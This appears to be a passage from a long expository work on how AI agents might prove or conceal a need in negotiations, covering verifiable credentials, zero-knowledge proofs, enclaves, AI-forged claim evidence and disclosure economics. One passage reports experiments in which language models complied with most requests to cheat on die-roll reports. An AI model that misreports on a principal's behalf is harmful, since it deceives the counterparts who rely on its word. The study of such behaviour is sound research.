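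The holder must therefore decide whether to trust the company. *Verifiable Credentials Overview v1.1* (Alkhraishi, Andrieu and colleagues, 2026) describes a companion specification that lets an authority publish which issuers it recognises and for what purpose. A health authority could use it to list approved fuel monitors. The holder would then rely on the authority's judgment, but would still depend on the company's gauge.

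A flawed record lowers the hospitals' average gain. If every high-need hospital can obtain the record, but so can a share q of low-need hospitals, the average gain per encounter is 1.2 − 1.4q, the same as when a share q of agents lie. If faulty gauges and bribes let 5 percent of low-need hospitals obtain the record, the gain falls from 1.2 to 1.13.

An accurate record can also mislead. A hospital with seven hours of fuel does not have high need if a tanker is due in three hours. If a fifth of low-need hospitals are in this position, the gain falls to 0.92, and better cryptography will not raise it. The holder also has to ask for evidence about the delivery.

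### Showing less than the whole record

The same record might include the hospital's fuel supplier and the number of patients on each ward, which the hospital has good reason to keep private. Selective disclosure lets the claimant choose which fields to reveal. In one method that Sporny and colleagues illustrate, the issuer signs a list of hashes in place of the fields the claimant may hide. A hash is a short fingerprint that is easy to compute from a text but practically impossible to turn back into it. The issuer computes each hash from the field's name, its value and a long random number.

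To reveal the reserve, the claimant sends that field with its random number. The holder recomputes the hash and looks for it in the signed list. The random numbers keep the other fields hidden. Without them, the holder could compute the hashes for 1 hour, 2 hours and so on until one matched.

Selective disclosure also makes it easy to mislead with true statements. A claimant can reveal the 7 hours and hide the field about the tanker. To prevent this, the holder can name the fields it wants to see before it considers a request.

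The claimant may want to hide the exact figure. A supplier that learned how soon the hospital would run out could raise its price. The monitoring company could sign a separate field stating that the reserve is under 12 hours, but only if it knew in advance that a verifier would ask about that threshold. A zero-knowledge proof is more flexible. It convinces the verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else.

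In this version, the company records a commitment to the reserve x, in whole hours, instead of x itself. The commitment is C = gˣhʳ, where g and h are public numbers and r is a random number that the company gives only to the hospital. The company computes C using remainders after division by a very large prime. C reveals nothing about x, and the hospital cannot find a different x that fits the same C, as long as nobody knows which power of g equals h.

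A reserve under 12 hours means that 11 − x is not negative. Dividing g¹¹ by C gives a commitment to 11 − x, which the holder can compute for itself. The claimant then writes 11 − x as four binary digits. With a reserve of 7 hours, 11 − x is 4, or 0100. The claimant sends a separate commitment to each digit and proves two things:

- Each digit is 0 or 1. The claimant answers a random challenge that it would have almost no chance of answering if the digit were anything else. The answer looks the same for 0 as for 1.
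- The digits, multiplied by 8, 4, 2 and 1, add up to the number in the commitment to 11 − x.

Four binary digits can express only the numbers from 0 to 15, so the holder learns that 11 − x is not negative without learning any of the digits. A hospital with 30 hours of fuel would have to write −19 in four binary digits, which is impossible.

The holder still has to trust the company's reading, just as it would with the full record. The figure stays private only if the claimant limits how many questions it answers, because four yes-or-no answers about different thresholds are enough to identify one value out of 16.

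Some of the tools for this are not yet finished standards. Alkhraishi and colleagues report that the W3C's specification for BBS, a signature scheme suited to private disclosure, was technically complete in August 2026 but waiting for another standards body to finalise the underlying cryptography.

### Which program is speaking

Many facts about a need are not in any signed record. The holder might still accept a model's word about them if it knew that the model does not lie. A secure enclave, a protected part of a processor, can provide part of this assurance by showing which program is running. The holder would still need evidence that this program does not lie.

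When the enclave starts, the processor computes a hash of the program it has loaded, which can include the model's weights and standing instructions. The holder sends a random number, and the processor signs it together with the hash, using a key the manufacturer built into the chip. The holder compares the hash with that of a program it has examined. If they match, and the enclave also signs the agent's messages, the holder knows that this model wrote them under these instructions. The holder still has to trust that the manufacturer's keys are safe and that nobody has broken into the chip. It also needs separate evidence that the model is honest, since the hash only identifies the model.

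Knowing which program ran does not show that its inputs were true. If the hospital's staff misinform an honest model, the enclave will still sign the model's false claim. A fuel gauge that signs its own readings would keep the staff from typing in a false figure, but they could still attach the gauge to a nearly empty drum.

An outside test can replace the enclave. In the system *AgentDID* (2026) proposes, an issuer tests which language model an agent uses and whether it can access the tools it lists, then certifies both. An enclave can also erase what it learns, which is useful when one side will disclose something only on certain conditions. Neither method protects an agent from manipulation during the conversation. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that no current identity tool can verify whether an agent's reasoning is genuine or the product of an attack.

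### Forged evidence

A photograph of a burnt-out generator used to be good evidence because a hospital with a working generator could not easily fake one. Image generators have made faking one much easier. In the hospitals' case, the claimant's cost of forging a picture, including the expected penalty, corresponds to the lying cost k. If k is less than 3, a hospital with low need gains by sending a forged picture that the holder will believe.

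Shoppers already use AI to fake evidence for refunds. *Police punish shopper after AI video used in fake crab claim* (Li, 2025) describes a customer in southern China who bought eight live crabs and sent the seller images of six dead ones. The seller refunded 195 yuan ($27), then noticed that the legs were oddly stiff. One video showed two males and four females, and another showed three of each. The police found that the customer had made a video with AI and detained the customer for eight days.

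The bedding company Boll & Branch received photos of torn sheets, and one photo still carried an AI watermark, according to Modern Retail's *From Boll & Branch to Bogg, brands are battling a surge* (2026). Digiday describes forged third-party documents as well: AI-generated shipping receipts for returns that customers never sent, and fabricated police reports about lost parcels. These cases came to light partly because the forgeries were poor, so they are weak evidence of how often good ones succeed.

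Insurers see the same problem on a larger scale. Aviva (2026) detected more than 18,400 suspect claims worth £233 million in 2025, and says that AI-generated images and altered documents are being used to support a growing number of claims, especially for cars. The total covers all suspected fraud, and Aviva does not say how much involved AI. Much of its home insurance fraud was exaggeration within genuine claims. Proof that a loss occurred does not prevent such exaggeration, just as proof of an outage does not show how much a hospital needs a generator.

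Many people see little wrong with such exaggeration. In a survey by Verisk, which sells data services to insurers, 36 percent of respondents said it was at least somewhat likely that they would strengthen a claim with a minor edit, even against the insurer's rules. Risk & Insurance's *Younger Consumers More Willing to Alter Insurance Claim Photos* also reports that 13 percent found it acceptable to create a photo of damage that never happened.

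Holders can make forgery harder by controlling how the claimant produces the evidence. Debevoise & Plimpton's *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026) lists options for insurers, such as photos from several angles with an object for scale, original files, and live video in which an adjuster tells the claimant where to point the camera. Live video matters because a claimant may fake a recording. When a Chinese shoe seller whom Li mentions asked a customer to cut up a pair of shoes and film the damage, the customer first sent what appeared to be an AI-generated clip.

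Signed records resist this kind of forgery because an image generator cannot produce the issuer's signature. But a fraudster can still try to deceive the issuer. If the fuel company relies on the hospital's photographs of the gauge, the record it signs is no more reliable than those photographs.

### Principals who mislead their own agents

A principal that wants to make a false claim can either tell its agent to lie or give it false information. Kolumbus and Nisan proved that a principal can gain by misinforming its own agent. Experiments on delegation show that people readily use an agent to cheat.

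Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, had 597 people play a game in which they saw ten die rolls and earned 1 cent for each point they reported, so reporting a six paid the most whatever the roll. One group reported the rolls themselves. The others delegated the reporting to a simple program. Some wrote a rule for each possible roll, some chose a set of example reports for the program to learn from, and some set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". A second study, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, gave very similar results.

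The table shows the approximate share of participants who were honest. The last column applies these shares to the hospitals, assuming that low-need hospitals are honest at the same rate and that the holder believes every claim.

| How participants reported | Honest participants | Hospitals' average gain |
|---|---|---|
| By themselves | 95% | 1.13 |
| By writing rules | 75% | 0.85 |
| By choosing examples | 50% | 0.50 |
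| By setting a dial | 15% | 0.01 |

The last column is only an illustration, because participants played for at most 60 cents and nobody's safety was at stake. The 15 percent is also a strict count, since any setting short of full accuracy counted as cheating. But the groups differed greatly, and people cheated more when they did not have to spell out the lie. Of these methods, choosing doctored examples is the closest to misinforming an agent, and "maximize profit" resembles telling a negotiating agent to get the best deal.

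In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both human and AI agents. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some dishonesty, with no clear difference between the two kinds of agent. The agents differed much more in how often they complied. Köbis and colleagues gave language models 55 requests for full cheating. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98 percent of the time, and Llama 3.3 79 percent. Human agents complied with only about 25 to 40 percent of such requests across this task and a similar one about tax evasion, although they lost money by refusing.

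Reminders about honesty reduced the models' compliance. The most effective reminder was an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the principal's own message. A hospital that wants its agent to lie would be unlikely to add such a ban. In a supplementary study, people who could choose an agent by its past reports preferred dishonest agents, which supports the worry that trust in AI agents would attract worse ones.

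These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may refuse more often. But an agent can refuse to lie only if it knows the statement is false, so as models get better at refusing, some principals may misinform their agents instead of asking them to lie. The agent could require signed records from its own hospital before it makes a claim, but the holder could check those records itself just as well.

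### Why a lack of need is harder to prove

A claimant can prove a need by establishing one sufficient reason for it, but to prove that it has no need, it has to rule out every possible reason. For example, a hospital whose backup generator has failed can prove it with a signed fault report. If a hospital shows no report, other agents can't tell whether its generator works or it is hiding the report. A test run would show that the generator works today, but not that the hospital has no other use for a second one.

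This asymmetry does no harm when the hospitals decide where to place the generator, because the hospital with high need wants to prove it. It matters in a sale, where buyers want to appear less needy. A buyer who values the generator at 3 would like to prove it, since the supplier would then lower its price from 9. But a buyer with a failed backup can keep quiet about the fault report and pose as a buyer who values the generator at 3, so the supplier keeps its price at 9 and the expected waste of 1.4 remains.

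With a complete register, a party can prove that it is not listed. Suppose the electricity company keeps an ordered list of the code numbers of all hospitals with an outage (14, 31 and 52) and signs each pair of adjacent numbers. Hospital 40 can prove it is not on the list by presenting the signed pair 31 and 52, which shows that no listed number lies between them. This proves that hospital 40 has no outage only if the list is complete. If the company learns of outages from the hospitals themselves, a hospital can stay off the list by not reporting.

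The same difficulty arises in proving that a hospital has no alternative. Signed refusals from five suppliers show that those five refused, but the hospital may have left out a sixth that agreed. To check the claim, the holder would need a complete register of spare generators in the region, and even this would not cover a generator that a neighboring factory might lend.

### Whose need is greater

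Even with complete and accurate records, the hospitals could still be unable to tell which of them needs the generator more. The values of 9 and 5 can be compared only because both hospitals measure benefit in the same unit. Economists usually infer how much people want things from their choices, including choices between gambles, but these choices determine a scale without determining its unit. Doubling every number on the first hospital's scale would not change any of its choices, but its 5 would become 10 and exceed the other hospital's 9.

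The economist Lionel Robbins argued in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932) that no observation can settle comparisons of satisfaction between people, because nobody can measure another person's satisfaction. In a 1938 comment, he retold the story of a Brahmin who said he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins did not share this view but thought science could not refute it. On this account, counting people as equally capable of satisfaction is an ethical assumption.

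Bargaining over a price can avoid the problem, because doubling one side's numbers doubles the product of the two sides' gains for every possible deal and so leaves the Nash solution unchanged. The problem is unavoidable when the agents have agreed to place the generator where it does the most good.

John Harsanyi, another economist, argued in 1955 that people make these comparisons constantly, by imagining that they have someone else's circumstances and tastes. If two people have similar backgrounds and react in the same way, there is no good reason to assume that one feels far more than the other. This reply works best for people who are alike, and it still relies on judgment, whereas Robbins asked for a measurement.

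The philosopher T. M. Scanlon suggested a different standard in *Preference and Urgency* (1975). Someone may be willing to go hungry to build a monument to a god, but their claim to other people's help with the monument is not as strong as a claim to help with getting food. On his standard, the strength of a claim depends on how urgent the interest is by criteria that others can accept, not on how strongly the person feels about it. The hospitals could adopt such a standard by agreeing to count the patients who would die within a day without power. Records could then show that one hospital has nine such patients and the other five. Two people whose agents plead for the same bicycle would find it much harder to agree on what to count.

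## When the ability to prove a need forces disclosure

Suppose the hospitals have agreed on what to count, and each can prove its own count. A claimant with a modest need may still prefer to keep its records private. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, showed why withholding records often fails to hide the need. They wrote about sellers who know the quality of their goods, but the argument applies equally to claimants who know their need. If proof is free and the holder knows that every claimant has it, the holder will infer that a claimant that says nothing has the lowest possible need. Economists call this result unraveling.

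### The unraveling argument

Suppose the claimant's need is a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely. The claimant can prove its need or say nothing, but cannot forge a proof. The holder lends one unit of generator time for each point of need it expects, so a claimant gets 4 units if the holder believes its need is 4.

Suppose the holder at first infers nothing from silence, so it assumes the average need and gives a silent claimant 3. Claimants with needs of 4 and 5 do better by proving them. Once they do, the silent claimants are those with needs of 1, 2 and 3, whose average is 2. A claimant with a need of 3 now does better by proving it, and the same reasoning repeats until only claimants with a need of 1 stay silent.

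| Needs of silent claimants | What a silent claimant gets | Who would rather prove its need |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | nobody |

The rows are steps in the players' reasoning, not rounds of negotiation. Players who think the argument through reach the last row before anyone sends a message. A claimant with a need of 1 then gets 1 whether or not it proves its need, and every other claimant would do worse by keeping quiet.

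Vague proofs don't help the claimant either. In Grossman's example, a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples may not lie about the number but may be imprecise. If the seller promises at least six apples, the buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised at least seven. The same inference limits the privacy of a zero-knowledge proof. Suppose a hospital can choose its own threshold and would get more hours for a smaller fuel reserve. If it proves that its reserve is under 12 hours, it has in effect revealed a reserve of 11. The figure stays private only if someone else sets the threshold, or if the holder's decision doesn't depend on a more exact figure.

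Milgrom proved the result without going through the steps. In equilibrium, each claimant gets at least what it would get by proving its need, because it can always do so. The holder's estimate is therefore never below the true need. A holder that reasons correctly is also right on average, so its estimates for the five types must add up to 15, the sum of their true needs. If no estimate is too low and the total is right, no estimate can be too high, so the holder learns every need exactly.

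Cheap talk always has an equilibrium in which the holder ignores it. Milgrom's game also has an equilibrium in which the buyer ignores even precise data and the seller provides none. Milgrom considered this unreasonable and required the buyer to act in its own interest after any report. A holder that has seen proof of a need of 5 has no reason to lend as if the need were 3.

The result does not depend on competition or reputation. Grossman thought it fairly obvious that sellers of good products would set themselves apart in a competitive market, so he studied a single seller whom the buyer has never dealt with and will never meet again. Many negotiations between AI agents are also one-time encounters with a single counterpart.

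### Proof in the generator case

If proof is free, a hospital with a need of 9 proves it and receives the spare generator. A hospital with a need of 3 has nothing helpful to prove, so the holder keeps the generator, which is worth 5 to it. The hospitals therefore achieve the full average gain of 1.2.

If the holder learned nothing from silence, it would expect the generator to be worth 4.8 to a silent claimant and would still keep it. A claimant with high need must therefore produce its proof, whether or not the holder is sceptical of silence.

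With different odds, the claimant might not prove its need. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (Titova and Zhang, 2025) points out that full disclosure can fail when the receiver has only a few possible actions, such as buying or not buying. A seller with a good product may not mind if buyers confuse it with a worse one, as long as they buy. Suppose the probability of high need were 0.5. An uninformed holder would expect a benefit of 6 and hand the generator over, so a hospital with high need would have no reason to prove it. If both types stay silent and the holder always hands the generator over, nobody gains by behaving differently. The average gain over keeping the generator is then 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 2 = 1, half of what it would be with full disclosure.

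The holder can avoid this outcome by announcing that it requires proof. Hospitals with high need will then supply it, and silence will really indicate low need. The problem doesn't arise when the holder lends hours in proportion to need, because every claimant gains by distinguishing itself from those with lower needs.

### What the argument requires

Each claimant above the lowest level of need must have evidence that distinguishes it from claimants with lower needs. It doesn't have to show that its need is no higher than it says, because no claimant in this setting would hide a higher need. This helps, since a need is easier to prove than its absence.

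Suppose only hospitals with needs of 4 and 5 have had an outage, and the only available record shows that an outage happened but not how severe it was. Both types show the record and get 4.5 each. The other three types have nothing to show and get 2 each. Escudé (2024), in *Covert Learning and Disclosure*, calls such evidence partially verifiable and notes that unraveling typically fails with it.

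Escudé also shows an exception. A sender that starts out uninformed and secretly chooses what to find out may disclose everything it learns, even with partially verifiable evidence. This happens when the sender can prove something better than what the receiver already expects. But the sender can still influence the decision by choosing what not to learn. For example, a hospital that suspects its backup generator is working can avoid testing it.

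The claimant must also lose nothing by showing the evidence, since it will keep quiet if it would lose more than it gains. The holder must know that the evidence exists. If some claimants have no records, a silent claimant may have a great need but no way to prove it. As Milgrom observes, the basic model in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." An agent that receives a few signed fields from a hospital's database can rarely verify such a statement.

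Full disclosure requires that the holder can consider everything the claimant shows. Milgrom analysed a buyer who can consider only some of the seller's data. The seller then presents the most favorable items, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst item presented. If a hospital has ten records and the holder will read three, the hospital shows its three strongest, and the holder assumes the other seven are no stronger than the weakest of these. The holder isn't misled, though it doesn't learn exactly how strong the other seven are. AI agents can read long files quickly, so this limit should matter less to them than to human negotiators.

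The claimant must also want the holder to believe its need is greater than it is, whatever its actual need, but it doesn't have to want unlimited help. When the hospitals shared running time and the claimant wanted 0.1 more than its need, it could convey only two levels of need through words alone. With free proof, the holder learns the exact need. If claimants with different needs all stayed silent, the one with the highest need would get less than it needs. Since it wants more than it needs, it would rather prove its need. The claimant's average loss falls from 0.041 to 0.01, the same as if it had committed in advance to telling the truth.

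### The reverse order in a sale

When the claimant has to pay, it wants the other side to think its need is small, so the chain of disclosure starts with the smallest need instead of the largest. Suppose a buyer values some generator hours at 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, the supplier has no costs, and the price is half of what the supplier expects the hours to be worth to the buyer.

If the supplier learned nothing from silence, a silent buyer would pay 1.5. Buyers with values of 1 and 2 therefore prove them and pay 0.5 and 1. The remaining buyers have an average value of 4, so the price for silence rises to 2, and the buyer with a value of 3 proves it and pays 1.5. The average then rises to 4.5 and the price for silence to 2.25, so the buyer with a value of 4 proves it and pays 2. Only the neediest buyer, with a value of 5, stays silent, and it pays 2.5.

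Withholding records therefore means opposite things in the two settings. A hospital deciding where to place a generator should treat a request without records as a sign of low need, while a supplier should treat a buyer's refusal to open its records as a sign of high need. An agent that applies one setting's rule in the other will misjudge its counterpart.

If the two sides in the earlier sale of the spare generator split the gain evenly, a buyer that proves a value of 3 pays 2, and a silent buyer pays 5. Every sale goes through, which avoids the expected waste of 1.4.

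But this works only if the buyer can prove that its need is low, which is often impossible. The buyer must also have some assurance that the supplier will share the gain. If the supplier can name a final price after seeing the proof, it will charge 3, and the buyer will gain nothing by disclosing.

### General conditions for full disclosure

A later paper, *Strategic Information Revelation* (Okuno-Fujiwara, Postlewaite and Suzumura, 1990), extended the argument beyond a single seller and a single scale of quality. In its model, players can make certified statements to each other before they play a game. The paper gives sufficient conditions for all private information to be revealed, and examples in which some stays hidden.

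Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez-Richet gave conditions for full disclosure that cover and extend the earlier results in *Certifiable Pre-Play Communication* (2014). They studied equilibria in which the other players attribute any failure to disclose to one particular type. This deters silence only if no other type would gain by being mistaken for that one. When the hospitals place the generator, the holder can attribute silence to the type with the lowest need, and in the sale, the supplier can attribute it to the type with the highest need. For one class of games, they showed that full disclosure is possible exactly when the available evidence is rich enough.

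Sometimes no inference from silence will make every buyer disclose its need, even when proof is free and complete. Suppose a buyer will buy both a generator and extra nurses but urgently needs only one, and the supplier raises the price of whichever it thinks is urgent. The buyer therefore wants the supplier to think the other one is urgent. If the supplier takes silence to mean that the generator is urgent, buyers that urgently need nurses will keep quiet, and vice versa.

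Competition between claimants won't always reveal what each of them hides from the holder. Milgrom and Roberts, in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that a decision maker may not need competition if it reasons strategically and knows both the relevant variables and the parties' interests. If it lacks this sophistication or knowledge, competition is not generally enough. One reason is that rivals can share an interest in silence. Two hospitals competing for the same generator would both keep quiet about a storm forecast that makes the generator's owner more likely to need it. The owner's agent must also know which facts matter. If it has never considered fuel deliveries, it won't notice that a claimant's records leave them out.

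### Whether holders are sceptical enough

Grossman's buyers can work out what a seller's silence means by reasoning alone, without any experience with the seller. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) found in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* that people often fail to do this. In their laboratory game, senders disclosed favorable private information to receivers and withheld unfavorable information, so unraveling was incomplete.

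How much the senders withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average, so withholding was not an obvious mistake. The receivers also acted largely in line with their own beliefs, but without repeated feedback many were not sceptical enough about what senders had withheld. Two AI agents that meet once will get no such feedback unless their developers or operators have provided it in advance.

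In the example with five levels of need, the unraveling stops early if more than half of holders are credulous. Suppose that a share n of holders always assume a silent claimant has an average need and lend it 3, while the others reason correctly. If only claimants with a need of 1 were silent, they would get 3n + (1 − n) = 1 + 2n on average. When n is above 1/2, this is more than 2, so claimants with a need of 2 also stay silent.

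If 60 percent of holders are credulous, claimants with needs of 1 and 2 stay silent and get 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 2.4 on average, while claimants with needs of 3 or more still prove their needs. The credulous holders therefore lend too much to the least needy claimants. In the original generator case, credulity about silence does no harm, because a credulous holder also keeps the generator when it sees no proof.

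Experiments with language models have tested related abilities but not this inference. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) built games from historical trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. The prosecution always wanted a conviction, and a language model played a court trying to reach the right verdict. The model received the evidence in three rounds, with the items that most favored conviction either first or last.

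Without special instructions, large models updated their estimates roughly as probability theory requires, though those estimates correlated only moderately with the calculated ones. Smaller models did worse. But the court eventually saw all the evidence, in an order set by a fixed schedule, so the models never had to account for why a prosecutor might be withholding something.

In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) had various models try to change the opinion of a small model, Llama-3.1-8B. Stronger persuaders had larger effects, and revealing part of the information often worked better than revealing all or none of it. The experiment drew on the theory of Bayesian persuasion, in which a sender commits in advance to a rule about what it will reveal and can gain from partial disclosure even when the receiver is perfectly rational. The topics were also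 matters of public debate, so the small model had no known set of records to check for gaps. The result therefore doesn't show that the small model was credulous.

A direct test would be to tell the holder's agent that the claimant has a checkable record, let the claimant withhold it, and compare the holder's estimate of the claimant's need with the average need of claimants that withheld their records. The bargaining agents that Miceli-Barone and colleagues studied were slightly too willing to believe claims they couldn't check, which gives some reason to expect that agents also won't be sceptical enough when a claimant withholds its record.

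A claimant's agent can make the opposite mistake. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models overestimated how rational people are. An agent with this tendency might disclose an unfavorable record to a human holder who would never have noticed it was missing.

Holders can also follow a rule instead of inferring what a missing record means. A column on voluntary disclosure at VoxEU, an economic policy website, recommends that policymakers help customers "understand the sound of silence". An operator can give an AI agent similar help with one sentence in its instructions, telling it to treat any request without a record as coming from a claimant with the lowest need. If claimants know the rule, everyone with a higher need will prove it. But the rule is harsh on a hospital that has no record because its fuel gauge broke in the same outage as its generator.

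### Privacy and the pressure to disclose

A claimant with a need of 4 may stay silent for a good reason unrelated to its need. Its records may name patients, or its principal may have forbidden it to share them. The holder sees only that the claimant has shown nothing and lends as if the need were 1. The legal scholar Scott Peppet raised this objection in *Unraveling Privacy* (2011). He argued that when people with favorable information disclose it for their own benefit, people who would rather keep theirs private must do the same or have others assume the worst.

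In the example with five levels, claimants as a group gain nothing from being able to prove their needs. They get 3 on average either way, because proof only moves hours from the less needy to the more needy. Suppose a hospital loses 0.4 in privacy by disclosing its records. Claimants with needs of 2 to 5 still disclose, since each would lose more by letting the holder confuse it with less needy hospitals. Claimants therefore end up 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 worse off on average than if no proof were possible. The holder benefits because it can match its hours to the actual needs.

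In a sale, the ability to prove values harms the neediest buyers. In the example above, a buyer with a value of 5 would pay 1.5 if nobody could prove anything. When the other buyers can prove their lower values, this buyer pays 2.5, even though it has disclosed nothing.

A rule that only limits what holders may ask achieves little, because claimants can still volunteer their records, as Grossman's apple seller volunteers a number. To stop the unraveling, lawmakers or marketplace operators would have to prevent claimants from offering proof or prevent holders from acting on it.

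Such a rule would also take away a credible way for claimants with high need to get help. If the second hospital couldn't show its fault report, the holder would keep the generator even when the second hospital's backup had failed, and the average gain of 1.2 would be lost. The case for a ban is stronger in a sale, where buyers with high need have no use for proof and pay more when others have it. But a ban there could also cause sales to buyers with low need to fall through again.

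A less drastic rule would limit how much detail a proof can contain. Escudé's model includes grades or ratings that certify only that the sender falls within a certain range. Suppose hospitals may prove only that their need is at least 4. The holder lends 4.5 to those that prove this and 2 to the others. Its average squared error is 0.5, compared with 2 without any proof, and each hospital reveals only whether its need is at least 4.

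The generator either moves or stays, so asking only whether the need is high is enough to achieve the whole gain of 1.2. A hospital can keep its patient lists and supplier contracts private, but it can't hide a low need, because a holder that can recognise every hospital with a need of 9 also knows that the rest have a need of 3.

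## When needs stay hidden although they could be proved

The holder can read silence as a sign of low need only if every claimant with a great need can prove it and wants to. Some claimants have no records. Others have good records but withhold them because the proof is expensive or because the other side would use it against them.

To compare these cases, suppose the claimant's need can be any number from 0 to 10, each equally likely. The holder again lends one unit of generator time for each point of need it expects. If proof were free and every claimant had it, the holder would learn every need.

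### Claimants without papers

In 1985 the economist Ronald Dye modelled situations in which proof may be missing. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu explain in *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) that such models assume nobody can verify a genuine lack of information. A claimant with an unfavorable record can therefore pretend to have none.

Suppose a claimant has proof with probability q, whatever its need. Claimants without proof are silent because they have no choice, and claimants with proof are silent if their need is below some threshold t. The first group makes up a share 1 − q of all claimants and has an average need of 5. The second makes up a share qt/10 and has an average need of t/2. The holder can't tell them apart, so it lends every silent claimant the average need of the two groups combined. A claimant with proof of a need of exactly t must be indifferent between showing it and staying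 silent, so this average must equal t:

t = [5(1 − q) + qt²/20] / [(1 − q) + qt/10]

Rearranging gives qt²/20 + (1 − q)t − 5(1 − q) = 0. The table shows the solution for three values of q.

| Claimants with proof | Threshold t, also the loan to silent claimants | Silent claimants who really lack proof | Shortfall for a need of 9 without proof | Holder's average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
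| 50% | 4.14 | 71% | 4.86 | 5.72 |
| 90% | 2.40 | 32% | 6.60 | 1.92 |
| 99% | 0.91 | 10% | 8.09 | 0.28 |

The holder most severely misjudges claimants who have a high need but no proof. A hospital with a need of 9 and no records gets 4.14 when half of all claimants have proof, but 2.40 when 90 percent do, because most claimants who show no proof are then hiding a low need. A hospital whose records show a need of 1 can hide them and get the same loan. As more hospitals connect their agents to signed records, holders will make fewer mistakes overall, but a hospital whose gauge has broken will find it harder to get help.

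If the holder instead assumed that any request without a record came from a claimant with the lowest need, claimants without proof would get nothing. The holder's average squared error would be 16.7 when half of claimants have proof and 3.3 when 90 percent do, well above the figures in the table. A holder that could commit in advance to a fixed loan for claimants who show no record would choose t. A larger loan would encourage more claimants to hide modest needs, and a smaller one would give too little to those who have no proof.

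Letting claimants prove that they lack proof would help more. If the fuel-monitoring company signed a statement that its sensor at the hospital was offline, the holder could lend that hospital 5, the average for claimants without proof. Other claimants could no longer stay silent and be treated as if they had no proof, so they would have to disclose their needs. This works only if hospitals can't disconnect the sensors themselves.

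In the original generator case, a hospital with a need of 9 proves it if it can, and the holder keeps the generator when it sees no proof. The average gain is therefore 1.2q, or 1.08 if 90 percent of hospitals have proof. It falls 0.12 short of 1.2 only because some hospitals that had lost their backup couldn't prove it.

### Proof that costs something

Boyan Jovanovic (1982) and Robert Verrecchia (1983) studied senders who all have proof but lose a fixed amount by disclosing it. The loss may be an auditor's fee or the harm that competitors, customers or regulators could do with the information.

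Suppose disclosing a need is as bad for a claimant as losing c units of generator time. If claimants with needs below t stay silent, the holder lends each of them t/2. A claimant with a need of t is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent when t − c = t/2, so t is 2c. If c is 1, claimants with needs below 2 stay silent and get 1 each. If c is 5 or more, nobody discloses.

A cost of disclosure hides small needs, but the resulting error is limited. If the cost is 1, the holder never misjudges a need by more than 1, because anyone with more at stake would provide proof. By contrast, if 10 percent of claimants lack proof, the holder can underestimate a need by as much as 7.6.

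Claimants bear the cost of proof. Before that cost, they get an average of 5 however well the holder can tell them apart. When proof costs 1, four fifths of them buy it, and the average loss across all claimants is 0.8. Cheaper proof can raise this loss because more claimants buy it. For example, lowering the cost from 4 to 2.5 raises the average loss from 0.8 to 1.25.

When the hospitals decide where to place the generator, the incentive to buy proof can be too strong. A hospital with a need of 9 will pay up to 9 to prove it, but moving the generator creates a joint gain of only 4. If proof costs c, the average gain per encounter is 1.2 − 0.3c. This is 0.9 when c is 1, but it is negative when c is between 4 and 9, and the hospitals would then do better if proof were impossible.

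When some claimants lack proof and showing it lowers the payoff of those who have it, the two effects reinforce each other. Bertomeu and colleagues give an equation that combines them. If 90 percent of claimants have proof and showing it lowers their payoff by 1, the threshold for showing it rises to 3.54, and claimants who stay silent get 2.54.

Their own model replaces both problems with a random cost that only the sender knows. If the cost is the same for everyone, the model reduces to the fixed-cost model. If the cost is zero or infinite, it reduces to Dye's, because an infinite cost has the same effect as having no proof. Between these extremes, a silent claimant may have a low need or an unusually strong reason for privacy.

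For example, suppose half of all hospitals lose nothing by disclosing their need, and the other half lose 2 because their records name patients. Silent hospitals get 1.41. The first group stays silent if their need is below 1.41, and the second if their need is below 3.41. Overall, 24 percent of hospitals are silent, compared with 20 percent if every hospital lost 1 by disclosing. Bertomeu and colleagues prove that uncertainty about these losses reduces disclosure when the losses are small or needs vary widely.

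They also tested their model on managers' forecasts of their companies' earnings. Many of these forecasts contained bad news, which managers would have withheld if everyone had the same positive cost of disclosure. They estimated that the costs were high on average and differed greatly between companies. A holder therefore shouldn't assume that every claimant that discloses has a great need, since some may disclose only because they lose little by doing so.

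### Holders with few options

Full disclosure can fail when the holder can only hand over a generator or keep it, and it can still fail when there is a third option. The following example is adapted from one about a seller in *Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2026). Suppose the holder lends a large generator if it expects a need of at least 7.5, a small one if it expects a need of at least 5 but less than 7.5, and nothing otherwise. Every claimant gains half as much from the small generator as from the large one.

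In one equilibrium, claimants with needs from 2.5 to 3.1 get the large generator, as do those with needs from 6.9 to 10. They all prove only that their need lies in one of these two ranges, and their average need is exactly 7.5. Claimants in between get the small generator. Those just below 6.9 wouldn't gain by proving their exact need, since it is under 7.5. Claimants with needs above 7.5 have no reason to prove more, because they already get the large generator. Full disclosure is another equilibrium, and the holder prefers it, so the holder should insist on exact figures.

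A holder can insist only on facts it has thought of. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure Under Unawareness* (Francetich and Schipper, 2025) studies a buyer who doesn't realise how widely suppliers' costs can vary. Suppliers with unusually high costs tell the buyer that such costs exist, because the contract would otherwise not cover those costs. If the buyer hasn't considered that costs could be unusually low, no supplier mentions it.

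### Sellers who set the final price

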